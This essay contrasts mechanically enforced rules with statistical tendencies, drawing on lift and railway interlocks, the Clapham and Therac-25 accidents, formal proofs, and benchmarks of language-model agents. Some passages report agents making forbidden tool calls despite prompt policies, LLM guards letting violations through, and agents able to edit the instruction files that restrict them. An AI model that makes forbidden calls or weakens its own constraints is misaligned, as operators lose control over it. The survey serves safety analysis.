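# Enforced rules and mere tendencies in autonomous systems

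## What makes a rule binding on a machine

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person approving each step, such as a driverless train, the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, or a software agent working in a company's files. Their builders and operators set rules for them. Some of these rules are enforced by a mechanism that leaves the machine no way to break them. Others depend on how the machine usually behaves, which can be very good and still allow occasional exceptions. Safety engineers and computer security researchers have long worked on this difference, mostly using different terms. Developers of language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools) now face it too.

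A goods lift might have the rule "never move while the door is open". An engineer can implement it by running the motor's current through a switch on the door frame. Opening the door cuts the current, which also releases a spring that clamps the brake. Alternatively, the engineer could keep the motor powered and use a controller, a program that receives the door signal along with its other inputs and has either learned from examples or been instructed in plain words to stop when the door is open.

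On an ordinary day both lifts stand still with their doors open, and an observer could not tell them apart. To be confident that the switch will keep its lift still tomorrow, one has to know only the state of some contacts, a spring and a cable, whereas to be confident in the controller, one has to know how it would respond to every combination of inputs it might receive, including those nobody thought of.

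### Terms

A binding rule is meant to hold every time its condition occurs, leaving the system no discretion. A demand is an occasion when the condition holds and the control has to act, such as when somebody calls the lift while its door is open. Enforcement is a mechanism built so that the required effect follows whenever the condition holds, under stated assumptions. For the lift's door switch, one assumption is that the contacts have not welded together. A tendency is frequent compliance that no mechanism enforces, so it can be described only by a rate.

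A rule's author may intend it to be binding, but enforcement depends on the system, which may only tend to follow the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey from IBM Research, describes a scale from "hard" mechanisms, which are deterministic, to "soft" ones, which depend on a machine-learning model and are not guaranteed to work. Instructions in a prompt are at the soft end, and Baracaldo calls relying on them "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo accepts such instructions as guidance but objects to treating them as a control.

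A tendency to follow a rule can still be useful. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that in the threat episodes of one benchmark, an agent that had not received the policy made forbidden tool calls more than 98% of the time. Giving the agent the policy reduced this rate to between 13% and 15%, a large improvement that still left forbidden calls in roughly one episode in seven.

Enforcement needs a predicate, a test on recorded facts that returns true or false, such as "the door contact is open." Baracaldo contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a program can match letter by letter, with the instruction to prevent hateful speech, which needs a trained classifier and will be misapplied when the classifier is wrong. No hard mechanism exists for some worthwhile rules. Baracaldo's example is the rule that a chatbot should not flatter its users, for which a soft mechanism is currently the best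 option.

Controls also break, and it matters which way. A fail-safe control is one whose expected failures leave the system in its safe state: a broken wire in the door circuit stops the lift exactly as an open door would. With a fail-open control the action goes ahead when the control itself breaks down, as when the controller program crashes and the motor still has power. (The word "open" is unlucky here. An open contact stops the lift, whereas a fail-open control lets it run.)

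The international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, similarly distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* illustrates the distinction with a shutdown valve. If the valve closes when nothing is wrong, production is lost, but the failure is safe. Failure to close is dangerous, and the defect can stay hidden until the next test or real demand.

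### Six requirements for enforcement

The following six requirements combine ideas from safety engineering and computer security so that readers can assess a railway signal and a software agent with the same questions. No standard lists all six together.

1. The mechanism can decide the condition from what it reads.
2. The readings are true.
3. Every governed action passes the check.
4. The same condition always gives the same decision.
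5. A refusal takes effect even when the mechanism breaks.
6. The governed system cannot alter the mechanism.

The door switch easily meets the requirement of a decidable condition because it senses the door, which is what the rule is about. Many rules depend on information that is harder to get. Whether an employee may send a file to someone can depend on the file's status and the recipient's employer, and the message may include neither. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies violations of this kind and reports that writing the rules into the prompt cut violations in the risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The models still lacked the fields they needed to apply the rules, so perfect obedience would not have been enough.

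The rule people state must also be translated into a predicate that a machine can test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing tools usually leave this step to a language model whose answer nobody validates, and that an automated check of whether the formal version follows from the original text is itself probabilistic. A mechanism may therefore enforce its predicate every time, even though the predicate differs slightly from the stated rule.

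Many rules need translating. *ActPlane* (2026) surveyed the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their coding agents. It found that 64% of the statements were policies, and that 74% of those policies depend on context nobody can fix in advance. Some context-dependent policies can still be written as predicates. For example, one rule in *ActPlane* blocks a code commit unless the test suite has passed, which a computer can check in its own record of events.

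A condition can be decidable even when the reading it depends on is false. A lift's door switch, for example, responds only to its contacts, not to the door itself. If a bent bracket presses the contacts together, the mechanism works as designed, but the reading is false and the lift moves with the door open.

The requirement that every governed action pass the check has the name complete mediation in computer security. For the lift, a second supply cable to the motor would defeat it. Software has many second cables. A check on an agent's tool calls covers the command the agent issues, but that command may start another program, which starts a third, and the check on tool calls covers neither. This is the reason *ActPlane* gives for moving the check down into the operating system, where all of these routes are visible. (How much a check can enforce in principle, even one that sees every action,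 is a question for the theory of access control.)

A decision is consistent if an open door always stops the lift, no matter who called it or how urgent the load is. Using a second language model as a guard does not guarantee this. *AgentPolicyForge* tested three off-the-shelf models as outside guards on the same proposed calls, and violating calls still got through in 10% to 17% of threat episodes, about the same rate as when the agent only had the policy in its prompt. A guard trained for the task did better, but it still has an error rate.

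The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, describes "hooks", which are commands that run at set points in the agent's work. They ensure that certain actions always happen, whether or not the model would choose them. For decisions that need judgment, a hook can instead have a Claude model evaluate the condition. This kind of hook also runs every time, but the model's decision is a tendency rather than an enforced rule.

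A rule can keep blocking an action after its enforcement mechanism breaks down only if the system has a safe state to default to. A lift can stand still with its brake on, but a rocket thirty seconds after launch has no safe state.

The lift cannot tamper with its own switch, but a program with broad rights on a computer can often edit the files that restrict it. *ActPlane* notes that agents increasingly maintain their own instruction files, so its design requires that agents not weaken constraints set by a higher authority.

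Security engineers split a control into a decision point, which grants or denies a request, and an enforcement point, which intercepts the request and carries out the decision. This split helps locate failures. The decision is unreliable when the system can't read a rule's conditions, relies on false readings, or gives inconsistent answers. A correct decision has no effect when requests bypass the enforcement point, or when that point has been tampered with or breaks down and lets requests through.

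### Reproducible output and enforced rules

The word "deterministic" causes a good deal of confusion here because people use it for two properties, and a system can have either without the other. Developers usually call a language model deterministic when the same input gives the same output, while engineers call an enforcement mechanism deterministic when the condition brings about the effect.

Reproducible output is hard to get from a language model, even without random sampling. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random. At a setting called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers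 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the sum. The server changes that order according to how many other requests it is processing. After the laboratory rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The number and type of graphics processors can also alter a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

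*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the model-serving software SGLang can produce repeatable output with an average slowdown of about 34%. This works even when the model draws its tokens at random, provided the user fixes the random seed.

Reproducibility does not make a model follow a rule. If a reproducible model deletes a database in response to a certain request, it will do so every time it receives that request. Reproducibility means that runs on the same input give the same output, whereas a binding rule covers every input that meets its condition. A thousand tested requests may all get acceptable, repeatable answers, but those results don't guarantee an acceptable answer when the next customer words the request differently.

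Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure these properties of agents separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They test whether an agent copes with rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". For consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs $\hat p$, and compute $(2\hat p-1)^2$. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. This is correct for a measure of consistency, but it shows why consistency cannot substitute for compliance.

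The door switch is the reverse case. Its contacts may weld together at an unpredictable moment, but it still enforces the rule. As long as the stated assumption holds, opening the door cuts the current, and engineers can measure the chance that the assumption fails, as they do for the protective functions of process plants. Calling such a mechanism "deterministic" describes the link from condition to effect and does not mean that failure is impossible.

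### What repetition does to a small failure rate

Suppose a control fails on any one demand with probability $p$. It works with probability $1-p$. If the demands are independent, it works on all of $n$ demands with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

A control that fails once in 100 demands sounds respectable. Over 100 demands it fails at least once with probability 63%, and over 500 with probability 99%. It passes the even-odds mark at the 69th demand. Making $p$ smaller only moves the problem along, because for any small $p$ the probability reaches about 63% after $1/p$ demands. With the 14.77% that *AgentPolicyForge* gives for an agent with the policy in its prompt, in the familiar half of the benchmark, ten independent threat episodes would produce at least one violation with a probability of about 80%. (The converse problem, how many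 demands without a failure it takes to support a claimed rate, is harder and comes up with driverless cars.)

How much a single failure matters depends on its severity, which averages hide. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with the worst grade of severity counting as 1. An agent that commits a worst-grade violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99. Because they recognize how good this score looks, they leave safety out of their overall average and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

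The formula depends heavily on failures being independent. Two fleets of 100 lifts might both have an average failure rate of 1 in 100, with every lift meeting 500 demands. If each control in the first fleet fails at random, nearly all the lifts will fail at least once, and they will fail about five times each. If the only fault in the second fleet is a switch that an installer mounted the wrong way round, one lift will fail all 500 times and the other 99 will never fail. Both fleets have an expected total of 500 failures, but a lift picked at random from the second fleet has a 1% chance of ever failing, where the formula gives 99%. Clustering makes a given machine less likely to fail at all, but makes it fail far more often if it does fail. It also makes failures harder to detect by testing, because an inspector who tries one lift from the second fleet will almost certainly find nothing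 wrong.

Failures can cluster in particular situations as well as in particular machines. A lift switch that sticks only in hard frost may have a fine record over the year and still fail on most demands in a cold week. Its yearly failure rate depends on the weather as well as the switch, so the rate no longer holds if the lift is moved to a colder country. Trying again does not help either, since the second attempt takes place in the same frost. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar criticism of the usual tests of AI agents, because a success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails on certain tasks from one that fails at the same overall rate on any task.

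### Random failures and design errors

The contrast between the two fleets rests on the distinction IEC 61508 makes between random hardware failures and systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the wording. A random hardware failure results from the degradation of parts and occurs at an unpredictable time, but engineers can predict the rate of such failures with reasonable accuracy because large numbers of parts degrade in similar ways. Every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the software, and only a change to the design, the manufacture or the procedures removes it. According to the standard, engineers cannot accurately predict the rate of systematic failures.

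A design error can go unnoticed for years until something triggers it, and it then causes a failure each time the trigger recurs. Lundteigen and Rausand add that if the trigger occurs at random, one can argue that the failures are random too. That seems fair, but the measured failure rate would then be the trigger's rate, which changes with the system's surroundings.

A backup protects against random failures but not against a design error it shares with the original. If two door switches in series each fail at random on 1 demand in 100, both fail together on 1 in 10,000. If they share a design error that shows up on 1 demand in 100, both fail together on 1 in 100, the same rate as a single switch.

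The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed in this way. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, both running the same software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that, about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, converting a number to another format caused an error that the program was not written to handle. Engineers had examined seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they reasoned that its value would stay within bounds, but they had not checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory. The conversion was part of a function carried over from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off.

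The specification's rule for such events was to record any exception and shut the processor down. Both units followed this rule almost simultaneously, the standby first, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The European Space Agency (ESA, 1996) published the finding that specification and design errors in the software had caused the loss.

The mechanism enforced the shutdown rule on both units. The engineers who wrote it had random hardware failures in mind, for which switching off a broken unit and turning to the spare is sensible. But both units were healthy, and the rocket had no safe state without them. The Inquiry Board remarked that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system", and recommended assuming that it is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

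In the standard's terms, a language model in a safety-related system that breaks a rule while its hardware is working has had a systematic failure, even if the failure looks random from outside. This helps explain why an enforced rule can deserve more trust than a tendency with the same measured failure rate. If a relay fails once in 10,000 demands and a model breaks its rule equally often, the only reason to trust the relay more is that its rate is better founded. The relay's rate comes from wear, which doesn't depend on who called the lift or how they phrased it, while the model's rate is an average over whatever situations somebody chose to test. Published rates for models vary widely. With the rules in the prompt, *AgentPolicyForge* reports violation rates of 13% to 15%, and *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* reports 40.7%, an average over models that ranged from 25% to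 85%.

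## Railway interlocking: a rule built into the mechanism

An interlock is a device that makes one action impossible until a stated condition holds. The lift's door switch is an interlock with a single condition. At a railway junction, several conditions must hold at once. A signaller can safely clear a signal only if the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another) lie the right way and no conflicting signal is clear. Railway engineers call the arrangement that guarantees this an interlocking, and they built interlockings from steel bars for more than a century before anyone wrote software for them.

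### The lever frame

In a mechanical signal box, the signaller works signals and points with a row of levers connected by wires and rods to the equipment outside. A lever standing back in the frame is "normal", and a signal whose lever is normal shows danger.

Take a junction where a branch joins a main line, so that trains from both end up on the same track. Lever 1 clears the main-line signal and lever 2 clears the branch signal. Lever 3 moves the points, which lie for the main line when the lever is normal and for the branch when the signaller has pulled it. An engineer would write the locking table like this:

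| Lever | Works | Condition for pulling it | What it locks while pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | main-line signal | lever 3 normal | lever 3 normal |
| 2 | branch signal | lever 3 pulled | lever 3 pulled |
| 3 | points | levers 1 and 2 normal | lever 1 normal |

In one common design, each lever slides a flat steel bar with notches cut into its edges. Small steel blocks lie between the bars and can move only sideways. When the signaller pulls lever 1, the sloping side of a notch pushes a block out of lever 1's bar and into a notch in the bar of lever 3, the points lever. The plain edge of lever 1's bar then holds the block there, so lever 3 cannot move until lever 1 goes back. If the signaller pulls lever 3 first, the notch in its bar no longer faces the block, so the same block stays in lever 1's bar and locks lever 1 instead.

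Suppose the signaller has pulled lever 1 for a main-line train and then tries to let in a branch train. Lever 2 does not move, because the points are set for the main line. Lever 3 does not move either, because lever 1 locks it. Only lever 1 will move, and putting it back returns the main-line signal to danger. The signaller can then pull lever 3, followed by lever 2.

Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $p$ be true when levers 1, 2 and 3 respectively are in the pulled position. The predicate for clearing the main-line signal is $\neg p$ (not $p$), and for the branch signal it is $p$. Since the frame also holds the points for as long as a signal is clear, it guarantees at every moment that

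$$s_1 \rightarrow \neg p \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2 \rightarrow p ,$$

where the arrow means "only if". No value of $p$ satisfies both predicates, so the two signals can never be clear together, even though the table has no direct lock between them. Three levers have eight combinations of positions, and this locking permits four.

The frame acts only on the positions of the levers, but the rule also concerns the points and the trains. If a rod to the points has snapped, or a train is already standing on them, the steel bars still lock and release the same levers.

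### Armagh and the Act of 1889

British railway companies long decided for themselves how much interlocking to install on lines already open. The Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways, could recommend improvements but could not order them. That changed after a collision near Armagh, in Ireland, on 12 June 1889.

A Sunday school excursion train carrying about 940 people stalled on a steep gradient, and the crew decided to divide it and take the front part ahead. The vacuum brake worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine, so uncoupling them left the rear part with only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels to hold it. It ran back down the hill into the following train. Staff had sent that train out under the time-interval system, which required a set number of minutes between departures. The collision killed 80 people and injured 260, about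 a third of them children.

Eleven weeks later the Regulation of Railways Act 1889 became law. It empowered the Board of Trade to make companies adopt block working on passenger lines, interlock their points and signals, and fit passenger trains with continuous automatic brakes. Under block working, a train may not enter a stretch of line until the previous train has left it, no matter how much time has passed. A continuous automatic brake acts on every vehicle and applies itself if the train separates, so when a crew divides a train on a hill, the brakes hold the rear part without the crew having to remember to set them.

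Interlocking would have made no difference at Armagh, where the points and signals were not at fault. But inspectors had been asking for it for years, and the disaster gave Parliament a reason to require it, along with block working and continuous brakes. Block working still depended heavily on staff. Signallers told each other about trains by telegraph, and they had to look for the lamp on a train's last vehicle to be sure that the whole train had left the section.

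### The track circuit

A track circuit detects trains automatically. It sends a weak current through the two rails of a section to a relay, an electrically operated switch. The current holds the relay's contacts closed, and the signal can show a proceed light only while they are closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and the current takes that shorter path. The relay loses its current, its contacts fall open, and the signal turns red.

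*Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) describes relays slightly larger than a car battery, with glass sides so that staff could watch the contacts move. Their design was almost as old as the twentieth century and had what Hidden calls an enviable reputation for reliability. In a gravity-drop relay, the contacts open under their own weight, so the safe movement does not depend on a power supply or a spring.

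This circuit is fail-safe because a "clear" reading needs current and an "occupied" reading needs none. A broken wire, a dead battery, a blown fuse or a burnt-out coil therefore gives an "occupied" reading, which only delays trains. If the wheels switched a current on instead, a broken wire would give a "clear" reading even with a train on the track.

At the small junction, a track circuit over the points adds a condition to each predicate. If $f$ is true when that section is free of trains, the main-line signal needs $\neg p \wedge f$ and the branch signal needs $p \wedge f$ (the symbol $\wedge$ means "and").

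Railway engineers call a failure that stops trains a right-side failure and one that lets them proceed into danger a wrong-side failure. Most ordinary faults in a track circuit are right-side failures, but the circuit does not protect against current from an unintended source.

### Clapham Junction, 1988

On 27 November 1988 a technician was connecting a new signal, WF138, near Clapham Junction in south London. The signal was meant to show a proceed light only if the two successive track sections beyond it, DL and DM, were free. An existing wire ran straight from the relay for DM to a fuse. The new wiring had to route the current through the relay for DL as well, so the technician had to remove the old wire.

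The technician disconnected the old wire at the relay but left its other end attached to the fuse. He pushed the loose end aside without cutting it back or securing it. Testing did not reveal the mistake. Two weeks later, on 11 December, he replaced the neighbouring relay and disturbed the wire, and its bare end touched its old terminal again. Current could now reach the signal without passing through the relay for DL.

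The predicate had been $f_{DL} \wedge f_{DM}$, and the wire reduced it to $f_{DM}$, so a train standing in DL, just beyond the signal, no longer turned the signal red.

The next morning's timetable had 29 trains passing through between 06:10 and 08:10. The early trains ran about five minutes apart, so each had normally left DL before the next approached, and the missing check was not needed. As the gaps narrowed, a few drivers saw a green signal turn yellow and assumed that the signaller had changed the route. A railway signal engineer told the inquiry that he would not have expected them to report it, and Hidden preferred his evidence to that of a colleague who was less sure.

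Then the driver of a train from Basingstoke saw WF138 turn red as he reached it, and stopped at the next signal to telephone the signaller. Although his train was standing in DL, WF138 showed a proceed light behind him. A crowded train from Poole came round the curve and ran into it, then struck an empty train on the next track. The accident killed 35 people and injured 484.

The relay for DL had opened correctly, but the loose wire gave the current another route. This is a failure of complete mediation, and people introduced it while working on the equipment, when an interlocking is at its most exposed. Nearly thirty years later, after a train collision caused by signalling work, RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) found similar factors and expressed concern that the railway industry might be forgetting some of Clapham's lessons. (RAIB is the Rail Accident Investigation Branch,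 the body that investigates British railway accidents.)

### The Cambrian line, 2017

An interlocking controls signals, but a red signal does not by itself stop a train. In 1988, a British driver approaching a yellow or red signal heard a horn, and the brakes came on automatically unless he acknowledged it. Once he acknowledged it, he was responsible for stopping the train.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) uses equipment on the train for enforcement. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, which have used ETCS since 2011, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to travel over a certain stretch of track and the speed limits that apply. The equipment on the train displays the limits to the driver and supervises the speed. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

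RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reports that shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a part of its permission that it had already given up and that another train now held. The radio block centre restarted, which was the designed safe response to such a conflict and happened 10 to 12 times a year. Permanent speed limits survived the restart because they were stored in memory that keeps its contents. Temporary limits were stored in memory that the restart cleared, so a separate server had to send them again.

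The server failed to send the restrictions because part of its program had stopped working, probably due to a corrupted database. RAIB could not confirm this because newer data had overwritten the logs before staff saved them. The same part of the program should also have checked that the radio block centre held the restrictions the signallers had entered. Without that check, the signallers' screen kept its data from before the restart and showed every restriction in place. The button for resuming service became active when it should have stayed disabled.

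Under the procedure, signallers compared the screen with a printed list before pressing the button. An error message appeared briefly on another terminal, but it was in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and the user manual did not explain such messages. The next morning, three trains passed over the line and no driver reported a problem. The fourth ran through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver then reported a fault with his display.

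The interlocking was not at fault, but the system handled a loss of speed restrictions in the opposite way to a loss of track circuit current. When a track circuit loses its current, the signal treats the section as occupied and stops trains. When the radio block centre lost its temporary speed restrictions, it treated the line as having none and let trains run faster. The restart was therefore safe against conflicting permissions but not against excessive speed. The system could have held trains to a low speed until the centre had confirmed its list of restrictions, so that missing data would slow trains down.

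The designer, Ansaldo STS, knew that the reload needed an independent check to reach the required level of safety and relied on the signallers to provide it. But the failure that stopped the reload also left old data on the signallers' screen, so their check was not independent. Ariane 5's backup had the same weakness because its two units were identical.

Ansaldo had already moved temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart for a French high-speed line, where signallers had no terminal on which to check them. It told RAIB that it had not considered the change necessary on the Cambrian lines because signallers there made a visual check. One of RAIB's five recommendations was a technical solution that would remove the need for that check. Stewart (2024), writing for Britain's rail regulator, recorded the last two of the five as closed.

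### Proving that an interlocking is safe

In the 1980s, British Rail and two signalling companies developed Solid State Interlocking, one of the earliest computer interlockings. It repeatedly reads the state of tracks, points and signals, computes the response, and sends out commands. The hardware and core software are the same everywhere, but each site has its own rules, which engineers call data although they look much like a program. *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, a 2015 paper on the Belgian version, notes that engineers prepared these rules by hand and could not test every scenario.

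Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof. The engineer first states the safety property. In a small worked example, Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, writes it as

$$\forall s\,\bigl(\text{proceed}(s) \rightarrow \exists r\,(\text{entry}(s,r) \wedge \text{safe}(r))\bigr).$$

Every signal $s$ that shows a proceed light must lead into a safe route $r$. A route is safe when the interlocking has reserved it for a train, its points are in the right position, no train occupies it, and no other reserved route overlaps it.

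A program called a SAT solver then looks for a combination of true and false values that the interlocking allows and the property forbids. If no such combination exists, the property holds. To demonstrate a failure, Eriksson deletes the check that track 1 is free from the rule for a signal. The solver then finds a case in which the signal is green, the points lead to track 1, and track 1 is occupied. The loose wire at Clapham removed a track check in much the same way.

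Real interlockings also remember things, such as which routes they have reserved, so one has to consider how each state leads to the next. A model checker does this by exploring every state the system can reach from its starting state. With three levers that means four states. In Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, the figure for a real interlocking is around $2^{2000}$, and their tool, SafeCap, uses proof by induction instead. For a property $I$, a starting state $x_0$, and any update from state $x$ to state $x'$, it has to show that

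$$I(x_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(x) \wedge \text{update}(x,x') \rightarrow I(x').$$

If the property holds at the start and no update can break it, it holds in every reachable state, so nobody has to list those states.

At the small junction, checking that each movement preserves the property "the two signals are never both clear" is not enough to prove it. Suppose lever 1 is pulled while the points lie for the branch. Only one signal is clear, so the property holds, but the locking table's condition for lever 2 is met, and pulling it would clear both. The proof fails, even though the locking never lets this situation arise. The stronger property from before, $s_1 \rightarrow \neg p$ and $s_2 \rightarrow p$, can be proved instead. It holds with all levers normal. Pulling lever 1 requires $\neg p$, pulling lever 2 requires $p$, lever 3 moves only when both signals are at danger, and returning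 a signal lever cannot break either condition. So every movement preserves the stronger property, and the two signals can never both be clear.

SafeCap does the same with about 50 properties and typically 10,000 possible updates, which requires half a million small proofs. Its longest reported run covered 112,560 updates and took 265 seconds. By 2021 it had checked 26 British interlockings and found both plain errors and places that were safe only because of another rule, which a later change might remove. It also raised false alarms like the one at the small junction. Engineers used it in addition to manual checking and testing.

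The properties to be proved are signalling principles, such as "points move only when no train is on them". Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, since drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and trains must sometimes share a platform. The proof also assumes that the trackside equipment matches the plans, that each input and output is wired to its function in the program, and that points shown as moving together actually do. A perfect proof of the logic for signal WF138 would not have prevented the Clapham accident, because the fault was in the wiring.

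### Checking the data in 2026

On an ETCS line, the onboard computer also depends on a large amount of data on distances, gradients and speed limits. In 2019 a French high-speed train on such a line went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. French investigators recommended using formal proof tools, among others, to evaluate ETCS data. The current European standard for railway software, EN 50716, highly recommends formal methods at all four safety integrity levels, which are bands of required reliability for a protective function. Its predecessor merely recommended them at the lower two.

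In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe how their company, CLEARSY, checks such data. One rule requires any two balises (transmitters fixed to the track) in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart when they lie on the same stretch of track. A solver tests every relevant pair and reports any that break the rule, which takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database.

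In this project a language model, Claude, drafted the rules and some of the data-preparation software. The solver checks the data against each rule. Engineers review what Claude wrote, including whether each rule matches the specification clause it came from.

The evidence for this work comes from the company that makes the tool. Lecomte and Germain consider 43 of the 147 rules in the specifications checkable from the track data they use, and had so far written 22 of those. They were still awaiting results from the human review and from a full run on the project's main databases.

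Software has also changed who can tamper with an interlocking. Someone had to be in the signal box with tools to alter a lever frame. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that once operators connect an interlocking to a network for diagnostics, updates or remote management, its safety also depends on cybersecurity. A proof applies only to the program the engineers checked, so they also need to know that the same program is still running.

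## Therac-25: a safety check that was sometimes skipped

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A software interlock should have kept the beam off whenever a certain moving part was in the wrong place, but in the last of the six accidents the program skipped that check. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could find out little about how the manufacturer had developed the software.

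### Two beams and a turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. The machine accelerated electrons into a beam, which it could use in two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration, and the beam then treated tissue near the surface of the body. In X-ray mode, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which reach deeper, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. Because the filter absorbed so much of the X-rays, this mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did.

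A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, with the magnets at one position and the target and filter at another. A third position held a mirror and an ordinary light, so the operator could see where the beam would land on the patient. The beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The computer read the turntable's position from three small switches.

The binding rule was that the beam could come on only when the turntable matched the chosen mode. A machine can easily check this condition. Breaking the rule is extremely dangerous because the patient gets the raw beam if the strong current used for X-rays flows with no target or filter in the way.

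AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both were existing machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their original hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start, decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, and relied on software for much of the checking. One programmer wrote its software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code.

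### The six overdoses

Eleven Therac-25s went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. A single treatment typically delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people exposed.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
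| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | died of cancer that November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, but lower than in 1987 | needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 | died of the overdose after three weeks |
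| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

The doses are rough, because clinics that later reproduced the faults measured very different amounts.

The machine could stop when something went wrong, but for faults it classed as minor it only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row. Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 low-dose warnings on some days, and the operator at Tyler testified that she had stopped paying much attention to them. The raw beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, and the operator pressed the key to continue, as she normally did after a pause. The patient was getting up from the table to fetch help when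 the second dose hit him.

### The counter at Yakima

The patient at Yakima in January 1987 was due to receive a total of 86 rads. After two small exposures to check the aim on film, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the mirror position to look at the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. The console displayed "beam ready", and he turned the beam on with the mirror still in its path.

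Leveson and Turner explain how the software came to allow this. Several routines ran side by side and communicated through shared variables:

1. A routine named Set-Up Test ran over and over while the machine waited to be ready. On each pass it added 1 to a variable named Class3.
2. A second routine looked at Class3. Any value other than zero meant that the turntable's position still needed checking, so the routine called a third one to check it. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.
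3. The third routine compared the turntable's position with the treatment and, if they did not match, set a fault flag.
4. Set-Up Test looked for fault flags. If it found none, it let the treatment go ahead.

Class3 only had to distinguish "check" from "don't check", for which 1 and 0 would have been enough. But the program kept adding to it, and Class3 was a single byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 brings a byte back to 0. If $c$ is the value of Class3, each pass did this:

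$$c \leftarrow (c+1) \bmod 256 .$$

On every 256th pass, Class3 was zero and the program skipped the check. The operator at Yakima gave the "set" command during one of these passes, so the program did not check the turntable or set a flag, and the full beam came on. The beam hit the steel mirror, which scattered it onto the patient.

Set-Up Test ran several hundred times while the machine prepared for a treatment, so the software often skipped the check during a normal set-up without anyone noticing. The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once each time, the check was off for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds. That would help explain why AECL's engineers could not reproduce the accident and spent a week checking the hardware before they turned to the program.

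An operator has no way of knowing the value of Class3, so it is reasonable to treat the moment of the keypress as random. It then meets the gap with probability 1/256, or about 0.4%. By the formula for repeated demands, the probability of meeting it at least once in 500 set-ups is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{500} \approx 86\% ,$$

and it passes 50% at the 178th set-up. The clinic at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in its first two years with the machine, most of whom would have come several times, so 500 set-ups is a modest number.

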